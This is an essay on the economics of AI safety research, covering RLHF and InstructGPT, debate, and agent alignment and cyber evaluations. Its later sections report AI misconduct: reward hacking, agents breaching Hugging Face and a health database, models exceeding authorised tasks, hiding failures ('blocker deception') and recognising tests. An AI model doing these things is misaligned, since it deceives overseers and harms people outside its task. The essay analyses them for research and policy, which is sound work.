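# How much of the value of AI safety research developers can capture, by kind of research

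## What does it mean for a developer to capture the value of safety knowledge?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers didn't intend. Universities, government institutes and charities fund some of it, and so do developers, the companies that build the most capable systems. Companies normally want a return on the research they fund. Economists use the word "appropriability" for how much of the value of a piece of knowledge the funder can turn into its own gain.

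Safety research produces several kinds of output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and is the standard example of safety-related research that paid its developers well. Safety evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to behave dangerously. Threat-model findings are evidence that a particular route to harm from AI is real, likely or avoidable. Some of these findings come from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a harmful trait so that they can study it. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. People usually contrast safety knowledge with capabilities knowledge, which is knowledge of how to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply.

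The captured share of a safety finding is the developer's gain from it divided by everyone's gain. A developer that earns 10 million dollars from a finding worth 100 million to the world has a captured share of 10 per cent. The remaining 90 million went to others, so it gave the developer no reason to pay for the work.

### Why knowledge is hard to keep

A good is rival when one person's use leaves less for others. An hour of computing time is rival because two laboratories cannot both use it. A method for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is non-rival because a second laboratory can use it without leaving less for the first. A good is excludable when its holder can keep others from using it, by secrecy, law or technical means.

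*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something available to all that people can use without reducing its availability to others. It also gives international examples of three other kinds of good. An oil reserve is a private good because using it leaves less for others (it is rival) and its owner can keep others out (it is excludable). Ocean fish are a common good because they are rival, but no one can easily keep others from catching them. Satellite networks are a club good because they are non-rival but excludable. Knowledge is always non-rival, so whether it is a club good or a public good depends on how well its holder can keep others from using it.

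A developer can usually capture only part of the value of its safety knowledge. Arrow (1962) explained why in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Information may cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to pass on, so anyone who buys it can reproduce it and destroy the seller's monopoly. Buyers also can't know what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying. A firm that uses the information privately instead of selling it still reveals some of it through that use, and its employees take what they know to other firms.

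The law only partly solves this problem. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. A patent office could in principle charge everyone who uses the metal because it resists heat. But another inventor who reads about the discovery and then tests chemically related metals has also used the information, and so has everyone who benefits from what he finds. Charging them all would require partial property rights of every degree. Much safety knowledge is valuable in this indirect way. For example, a demonstration that one training method produces a deceptive model is useful mainly because it helps other researchers decide where to look next.

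### The case that firms underinvest

In 1959, Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, had drawn out the consequence for research spending in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. Society should spend on research as long as the benefits exceed what the same resources would have produced elsewhere. A firm compares only its own expected revenue with its own expected cost. The two calculations agree when a firm can predict what it will find and can sell the full value of it. They differ for basic research, whose results tend to be useful in fields nobody foresaw and often serve mainly as inputs to other research. Nelson gave the example of Louis Pasteur, who was looking for something else when he accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera and later found that a fresh culture did not kill them. A firm that made a lucky discovery like this would often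 find that it was useful in an industry the firm was not in.

Arrow reached a similar conclusion more formally. He expected a free enterprise economy to underinvest in research for three reasons: research is risky, a firm can capture only part of what its research produces, and information yields increasing returns in use, since a firm can apply the same discovery to one unit of output or a million. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research.

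Arrow also showed that an inventor with perfect property rights would still not capture all the value of a large advance. Suppose a competitive industry makes a product at unit cost *c* and sells it at that price, and an invention lowers the cost to *c′*. If the saving is moderate, the inventor charges a royalty of *c* − *c′* on each unit. The price doesn't change, so consumers gain nothing and the inventor captures 100 per cent of the realised benefit. If the saving is so large that even a monopolist using the new method would choose a price below *c*, the inventor earns most by setting a royalty that lets the price fall to the monopolist's price, and consumers keep part of the benefit. Arrow tentatively concluded that private incentives are biased against major inventions.

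The two economists differed on large firms. Nelson thought a company with many lines of business was better placed to support basic research, because an unexpected result is more likely to be useful somewhere in it. Arrow found that a monopolist would gain less from an invention than an inventor could earn by licensing it to a competitive industry, because the invention would replace profits the monopolist already has. His one caveat was that appropriability may be greater under monopoly. Both effects could apply to a large AI developer, which has many places to use a general finding but less to gain from improving a product in a market it already dominates.

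Capture itself causes a loss. Once knowledge exists, it does the most good when everyone can use it for free, so insofar as a firm manages to charge for it or hide it, too few people use it. For most inventions the loss is forgone output, but for a method of preventing accidents it also includes the accidents the method would have prevented at companies that did not have it.

Nelson revised part of his account in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006). He still agreed with most of the old paper but wrote that he had been partly influenced by the belief that basic research proceeds with little awareness of practical use. His own study of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to new theory in physics. Nelson placed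 computer science among the fields where people pursue deep understanding with practical problems in view. He had also assumed that nobody could patent laws of nature, but by 2006 firms held patents on isolated genes. General research can therefore earn a firm more than the 1959 argument suggests, especially when the puzzle arises in the firm's own product. This is relevant to safety research because much of it starts from a deployed model that behaved unexpectedly.

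Nelson also objected to describing universities and public laboratories as repairs to a "market failure", because he thought this explained little about how those institutions work. The presumption of underinvestment has nevertheless lasted. In *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies acknowledged serious theoretical objections to public support for research but judged that the empirical evidence still favoured the presumption.

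### How firms capture value in practice

Firms do a great deal of research, and they would do almost none if they could capture none of its value. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing how firms profit from their research. The managers rated each means of protecting a new process or product on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

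| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Lead time is the advantage of being first. Moving down the learning curve means getting cheaper and better at something by doing more of it. Managers rated both well above patents, which gave most industries only weak protection. Drugs were the one heavily sampled industry where a majority of managers thought product patents strictly better than every other means. Levin and colleagues say this is probably because a patent holder can easily show that a rival's molecule is identical to the patented one, whereas components of complex systems are much harder to compare. Computer makers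 rated product patents 3.4, while drug makers rated them 6.5.

Secrecy protected processes better than products because a firm can hide what happens inside its factory, but it wants customers to see and handle what it sells.

A second survey, in 1994, found secrecy much more prominent than it had been in 1983. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) collected answers from 1,478 research laboratories. They asked what percentage of innovations each means had effectively protected, which is more concrete than a seven-point rating. Secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50 per cent for new products, and patents scored lowest of the major mechanisms. In the 33 industries that could be matched across the two surveys, the number where secrecy ranked first or second for products rose from none to 24. For processes it rose from 12 to 31. Cohen and colleagues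 could not say what had caused the change. When asked why they had declined to patent an invention, firms most often said that rivals could legally invent around the patent, and 24 per cent gave the information a patent discloses as their chief reason.

Lead time tended to go together with sales, service and manufacturing capability, closely enough that Cohen and colleagues treated them as one strategy. They read this as support for David Teece's argument in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that the private value of an innovation depends heavily on the capabilities of the firm that exploits it. These capabilities are complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides an idea to profit from it. For an AI developer, they include data, computing power, customers and a brand. If two developers know the same training method but one has ten times the customers, the method is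 worth far more to that developer, even though neither can keep it from the other.

These surveys are old, cover only manufacturing and record managers' opinions. Percentages of innovations can also mislead when a few innovations hold most of the value. The figures don't directly measure AI companies, but the reasons behind them are more applicable. A training method is one component of a complex system, and a rival would use it inside its own data centre, where the patent holder cannot see it. Developers therefore probably rely on secrecy, speed and complementary assets, as makers of complex machinery did, and get little from patents.

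### Two ways for value to escape

All of these means protect a firm's advantage over its competitors. But a developer can lose value to people who take no part in the market, as well as to other firms.

Spillover to rivals is the part of the value that competitors gain by copying or learning from the work. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, in *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), described the effect on incentives: when other firms free-ride on a discovery, the social return to the research rises but the private return does not. External benefit is the part that goes to people other than the developer, its customers and its rivals, such as those spared an accident. Someone who avoids an engineered disease because a developer learned to make its model refuse certain questions gains enormously, but she will probably never know it, and the developer cannot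 charge her for it.

A developer that keeps a safety technique secret can stop competitors from using it, but bystanders whom the developer's own systems would have harmed still benefit without paying. Secrecy may also reduce the external benefit, since rivals' systems remain as dangerous as they were, and the developer gains nothing from that reduction. To capture the external benefit, a developer needs some arrangement that makes it pay for harm or rewards it for avoiding harm, such as a law that makes it liable for damage.

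An invented example shows how much depends on whether more of the value a developer fails to capture goes to rivals or to outsiders. Projects A and B each cost a developer 20 and are each worth 100 to the world, excluding what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Project A gives the developer 40, its rivals 40 and outsiders 20. Project B gives the developer 5, rivals 15 and outsiders 80. Either project would give the world a net gain of 80, but the developer would gain 20 on A and lose 15 on B, so it funds only A.

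If the developer could take the rivals' whole gain for itself, Project A would yield 80, four times its cost, while Project B would yield 20 and only break even. This assumption is generous, because secrecy alone only denies the 15 to rivals. The developer would have to license the work at the full price or win an equal amount of business to receive it. So stronger protection of intellectual property makes an already attractive project more attractive and does almost nothing for the one whose value goes to outsiders.

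A developer may fund a project even if it captures only a small share of the value. Project C also costs 20 but is worth 1,000, and its developer captures 5 per cent, the same share as in B. That share is worth 50, so the developer funds C, and prefers it to A. A developer that captures a share *s* of a project with value *V* and cost *K* gains by funding it when *sV* is greater than *K*. The share must therefore exceed *K*/*V*, which is 20 per cent for A and B and 2 per cent for C.

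American research spending as a whole looks somewhat like Project C. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports private spending of $463 billion a year and public spending of $138 billion, although firms miss much of the value of what they find. It also cites evidence that total spending is still well below the best level. Both can be true because a developer that captures a low share of a project's value can still fund it, but spend too little on it. If spending another 20 on Project C would add 200 to its value, the developer would capture only 10 of that and decline, though the world would gain a net 180. A low share also affects which projects a firm prefers when it cannot fund them all.

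### How far "public good" fits

In a paper published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Blomquist and colleagues think that markets may under-provide AI safety for roughly the same reason that Project B goes unfunded. A company that takes safety measures bears their costs, but the benefits spread beyond it, so each developer or country can wait for others to pay.

They apply the label unevenly. It fits the outcome best, because if AI systems are reliable and catastrophes are rare, everyone is safer, and no one can withhold that safety from a particular country, just as no one can withhold a stable climate. It hardly fits the inputs, since computing power, research money and skilled people are both rival and excludable. Knowledge lies in between. Laboratories can share open-source evaluation tools and testing protocols widely without any loss of value, but the expertise needed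 to apply them is scarce and concentrated in a few institutions.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that advances in interpretability or robustness eventually reach the whole field, even if intellectual property restricts them for a time, and they mention the field's history of open preprints and open-source work. That openness is a custom, and the manufacturing surveys suggest that habits of secrecy can change a good deal in about a decade. Safety knowledge is always non-rival, but the company that holds it partly decides how excludable it is. A developer that stops publishing turns a public good back into a club good, at least until its staff leave or its rivals work out the same thing.

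A private actor can also have reason to pay for a public good. The political economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for cases in which some actor gains enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others contribute. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states, which might fund safety work in their own interest and benefit the world as a result. The developer in Project C is in the same position.

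The harder complication is what they call safety-capability entanglement. Some safety measures also make a system more capable, and others need a very capable system to work. Sharing such a measure spreads the capability too, which gives states a security reason to withhold the measure. A developer may have both that reason and a commercial one, and an outsider who sees only that it did not publish will have trouble telling which reason it acted on.

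## Why did training on human feedback pay its developers?

Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 to find out whether people could steer an AI system by judging what it did. In 2022, the company was using RLHF to make its commercial language models more useful.

### How RLHF works

A developer first trains a language model on a vast amount of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model trained only this way may answer a question or continue with more questions, since web pages contain both.

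RLHF trains the model further in three steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

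A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the rankings. If answer A has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B has score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these predictions to the raters' choices as closely as possible.

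Nobody has to read the answers in the third step, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a lot of training. But the language model learns whatever earns a high score. If raters tend to like confident answers, the model can raise its score by sounding confident when it is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developer wanted.

### From safety project to product

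Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, later explained why he had started it. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was in a position to do serious harm. He wanted to work on those problems, but most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. RLHF was a way to show them that it could work.

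Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered using feedback from an algorithm. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival developer Anthropic, convinced him that human feedback would be more persuasive. The first experiments trained simulated robots and players of Atari games. A prototype with language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to go beyond RLHF, then built a larger team that finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over the team and improved the result until it seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe eventually led the work to put it into OpenAI's products.

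In 2017, there was little reason to expect a financial return from training on human feedback. The project's main purpose was to prepare for problems with much more powerful systems, and its first results were in video games. It paid because OpenAI later also built large language models, which turned out to need this kind of correction. This fits Nelson's argument that a firm with many lines of work is more likely to find a use for an unexpected result.

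### What the InstructGPT study found

Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors' demonstrations and other training examples covered about 13,000 prompts, and the contractors' rankings covered 33,000. The reinforcement learning step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

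Most of the prompts came from people who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could experiment with its models. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts per user and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Nearly half the prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a short story. Classification and questions about a supplied passage, which are common in academic tests, made up only about 6 per cent.

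Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had the same architecture but 175 billion parameters. Since a smaller model costs less to run, a developer could use RLHF to give customers answers they liked better at a lower cost. The result means that GPT-3 had abilities that ordinary customers could not easily use, and that a modest amount of human feedback was worth more to them than a hundredfold increase in size. The small model may still have known less than the large one and been able to do fewer things.

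Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when the GPT-3 prompt included a few examples to help it follow instructions. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference was not limited to the people who had trained it. But OpenAI had hired both groups, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method aligned the model to the preferences of a specific set of people, mostly their contractors and researchers.

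InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 were uneven across the measures usually counted as safety. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

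Economic incentives would lead us to expect this pattern, though one study can't establish the cause. A customer who asks for a summary benefits directly when it contains no invented facts, and can reward the developer by paying for the service. The people a biased output misrepresents are often not customers. Raters who judge whether an answer is useful to the person who asked will mostly push a model towards what that person values. The developer may therefore capture more of the value of some improvements than of others, even when the same technique produces them.

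Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension, one of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, and one of translation from French to English. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning that making a model behave as intended had lowered its performance on other tasks that people may care about. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning, and raters liked the resulting model just as much.

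How much a safety technique worsens a model's performance affects whether developers will adopt it voluntarily. If a technique makes a model safer but worse at its job, the developer loses sales to competitors that skip it. RLHF worsened performance only slightly and benefited customers a lot, so even a developer that cared nothing about long-term safety had a commercial reason to use it.

### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF?

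OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it at the end of November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they had seen. The value of a technique to a firm is the firm's profit with that technique minus its profit with the next best alternative. If some simpler method would have produced nearly as good a chatbot, RLHF itself earned OpenAI little.

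In early 2023, Christiano responded to people in the AI safety community who feared that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He thought RLHF was not yet very important to revenue, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and developers could fix many obvious problems in cruder ways. He expected it to matter more over time, but thought others would have adopted it by then anyway.

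Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in that community, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

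Christiano replied that OpenAI's underlying models had also improved a good deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT had a conversational interface anyone could use, and that the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on good examples of dialogue would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted a developer could easily write such examples. He thought RLHF gave much finer control, including over the offensive or controversial remarks that had ruined earlier chatbots.

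Habryka and Christiano disagreed about the $10 billion partly because they were counting different kinds of investment. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google, so his figure was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano had first taken the claim to be about a narrower kind of investment, and said he would probably agree with it on Habryka's definition. They still disagreed about how much of the effect to attribute to RLHF, and about how soon someone else would have produced it.

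Habryka's $10 billion estimate is also weak evidence of how much OpenAI gained, though it is better evidence that RLHF had large economic effects. He thought that most of the $10 billion was probably spending inside Google and across the rest of the industry. Money that rivals spend to catch up is not income for OpenAI, and may well reduce its income later.

OpenAI sold two closely related models that could help separate the effect of RLHF from that of its alternatives. Of the two, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, only the later one used reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. However, text-davinci-002 had learned to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so the comparison was between two ways of using human feedback. The models may also have differed in their other training data.

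The InstructGPT study is a cleaner test, and its result is less favourable to Christiano. Raters preferred the full RLHF model to one with only supervised fine-tuning about 73 per cent of the time. That is a clear advantage over imitation learning, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were or how much more anyone would have paid for them.

Habryka also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved aggressively towards users when it appeared in February 2023. He relied on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it for a few months with the next best method after RLHF. If the guess was right, Habryka argued, that method had produced a chatbot that was not commercially viable, and RLHF was what had made other chatbots viable products.

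One participant in the discussion answered that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA had not done, although neither used RLHF in the strict sense. Another participant noted that Sydney could search the web and that users were deliberately planting pages for it to find. Sydney is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in particular, but better evidence for others' suggestion that a method's commercial value may lie in how rarely models trained with it do something terrible. Two models can have similar average scores on ordinary tests while only one is fit for a large company to release under its own name.

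Comparing releases of the same chatbot, with the same interface, with and without RLHF would settle the dispute, but no one involved had that comparison. Human feedback in the broad sense, including written demonstrations and imitation of highly rated answers, was clearly worth a great deal to OpenAI. How much the reinforcement learning step added is uncertain.

### A published method

OpenAI did not keep RLHF secret. Ouyang and colleagues described the steps, the algorithm and the amounts of data they used, and earlier papers had already set out the basic idea. Other researchers soon built on it. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists three later methods that train on human preferences without necessarily learning a reward function:

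- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the language model on the comparisons directly.
- Identity Policy Optimization (IPO) also learns from pairs of answers but doesn't presuppose a reward model.
- Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label that says whether a single answer was desirable, so nobody has to compare two answers.

Each method removes a step or component from the original RLHF process, which made it easier for rivals to get similar benefits. OpenAI protected RLHF with neither patents nor secrecy, two of the means of protection covered by the manufacturing surveys, so it had to profit in other ways. The InstructGPT study shows how OpenAI's data helped.

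Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared both with a model trained on OpenAI's own demonstrations. All three models used supervised learning, so they differed mainly in their data. Raters preferred the FLAN model to OpenAI's 30 per cent of the time, and the T0 model 27 per cent. The test used prompts from OpenAI's customers, which favoured OpenAI's model, but those customers were the people OpenAI wanted to please. A rival who had read the paper still did not have their prompts.

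OpenAI also lacked suitable prompts at first. People rarely gave GPT-3 the kind of instructions needed for training, so the contractors wrote prompts themselves, basing some on what waiting-list applicants had said they wanted to do. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT models on those prompts. Customers then gave these models real instructions, which OpenAI used to train better models. A company with more users could therefore get more out of the same published method, which made its customers and their prompts complementary assets.

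This advantage was limited, because a large company could easily afford forty contractors and some tens of thousands of prompts, so a determined rival could assemble its own. OpenAI mainly had a head start. By Habryka's account, almost no other laboratory apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, had built its own RLHF pipeline when ChatGPT came out. Rivals had been able to read about the method for years, but most did not see how much it was worth until ChatGPT's release. They then had good reason to copy it, but OpenAI already had the users.

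### Why debate and amplification have earned less

RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Christiano and Irving were both interested in what to do when people can't. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a flaw in an argument is easier to spot when an opponent points it out. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to AI assistants, and combining their answers. The developer trains a new model to reproduce the combined answer, uses that model as the next assistant, and repeats the process with harder questions.

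Amplification and debate address the same basic problem as RLHF and use much of the same machinery, such as learning a reward from a costly judge, but neither became a standard part of commercial products as RLHF did. Christiano hoped to have a prototype of amplification with language models around the end of 2018, which proved far too optimistic. He also expected debate and splitting questions into parts to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and later judged that he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. The methods needed much larger models than he had thought, whereas RLHF already worked on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

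Debate and amplification would probably be hard to profit from even with better timing. RLHF improved answers that raters could judge, and customers could mostly judge them too. Someone who asks for a polite email can see whether the model has written one. Debate and amplification are meant to improve answers to questions that people can't easily check, such as whether a long proof or a complicated security review is correct. A customer who can't tell a sound review from a plausible but faulty one won't readily pay more for the sound one. This may be a harder problem than the one Arrow described, where buyers can't judge information before buying it, because these customers may still be unable to judge it afterwards.

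Human-feedback research earned the most where it dealt with the most visible problems. Christiano defended RLHF partly as a first step towards harder problems, but warned against treating every improvement to it as progress on alignment. A developer guided by revenue has a strong reason to take that first step, but less reason to go on to the harder problems.

### Selling agents that stay within their limits

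That may be changing as developers sell agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A person can read a chatbot's answer and ignore it, but an agent may have deleted a file or sent a message before anyone looks, so its customer has much more reason to care whether it does only what it was asked.

OpenAI now advertises this quality. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced its new flagship as the most intelligent and aligned model in the world and told customers they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence". It also reported a new test, informed by an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production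 safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent.

Buyers should be careful with that zero, because a company that sells alignment as a feature also chooses which measurements to advertise. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, in its own simulations, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. The two tests measured different things, so both results can be correct.

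Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over the same quality. It had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own tests found more of what it called deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

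Jain also described a trade-off. Mint reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This resembles the alignment tax of 2022 but is harder to remove, because customers pay for an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, and such an agent is more likely to try something it has no permission to do. Reward hacking could make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for reporting that a task is finished can earn the reward by leaving out the part that failed.

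The shelving is good evidence that alignment failures can now stop a product launch. It is weaker evidence that customers alone would make a developer fix them, because OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time. Rai noted that one of OpenAI's experimental models had accessed an Australian health system database. Most patients in such a database are not OpenAI's customers, so the benefit of keeping an agent out of it is largely external.

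OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 to replace GPT-6.1, some weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had used the time to establish stronger safeguards. After a separate incident with a different model, it had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which also announced a cheaper model for everyday work, put professional results, efficiency and cost ahead of alignment.

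The new models did not clearly improve on the faults that had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This is close to one of the two failings Jain had named, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate heading for "blocker deception". Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1.

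OpenAI thus had enough to lose from an unreliable agent that it withheld one, but it then released another that still had a measurable problem with honest reporting. Because OpenAI captures only part of the benefit of further work on such problems, it may have stopped well before outsiders would have wanted. Customers can't easily tell how far that work went. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi argues that steady scores may therefore hide a decline.

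## Who gains from better safety evaluations?

A customer can't tell how often a model hides its failures, or how much harm it could do if misused, unless someone tests it. A safety evaluation has four parts: a set of tasks, a way of drawing out the model's full ability, a score, and a rule for acting on the score. Developers profit mainly from what they learn about their own models. Much of the other value goes to rivals, governments and people who have never used the model.

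### The parts of an evaluation

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest hacking test so far. In the test, called Zero Energy, a model tries to break into a simulated computer network, known as a cyber range.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. A model succeeds if it recovers the password hash of the research section's main administrator account. The hash is a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to take control. AISI did not plant a route, so the models had to find their own.

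Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, gave them a computer with hacking tools, and told them the goal but not how to reach it. Testers must also decide how long a model may work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its smaller hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time. It allows up to 100 million on its ranges. Under the lower limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and without the limit it also solved the sixth on every attempt. Testers can therefore change a model's score by changing the token limit.

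Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The results are less clear as evidence about real companies. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to reach only by breaking in, and no human defenders were watching. The results are therefore good evidence about what these models can do inside an unguarded network, but much weaker evidence that the models could get into a guarded one.

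The decision rule connects a score to an action. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, the Astra models' behaviour on the range supports OpenAI's rating of both as Critical.

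### Who benefits without paying

Companies that hackers might attack have a lot to gain from Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, used the result to urge all of them to strengthen their defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the NCSC's advice, which includes fixing vulnerabilities within hours and disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch. A hospital that avoids an attack by following this advice doesn't have to pay AISI or OpenAI for the benefit.

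Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of the advice was new and that only the urgency had changed. The external benefit of the test is therefore the harm that organisations avoid by acting sooner. This benefit could be very large, but it is hard to measure because nobody knows how many organisations will act.

Other developers gain because anyone can reuse a good test. AISI's earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has run the test on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI also ran it on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, so open models were roughly seven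 months behind the leaders on this kind of test.

Building a range is expensive, but testing one more model on it costs little beyond computing time. A shared test also becomes more useful as more developers use it, because buyers and governments can compare the scores. A developer that published its range would therefore help its rivals, but if it kept the range private, it would lose the comparisons that make a score informative.

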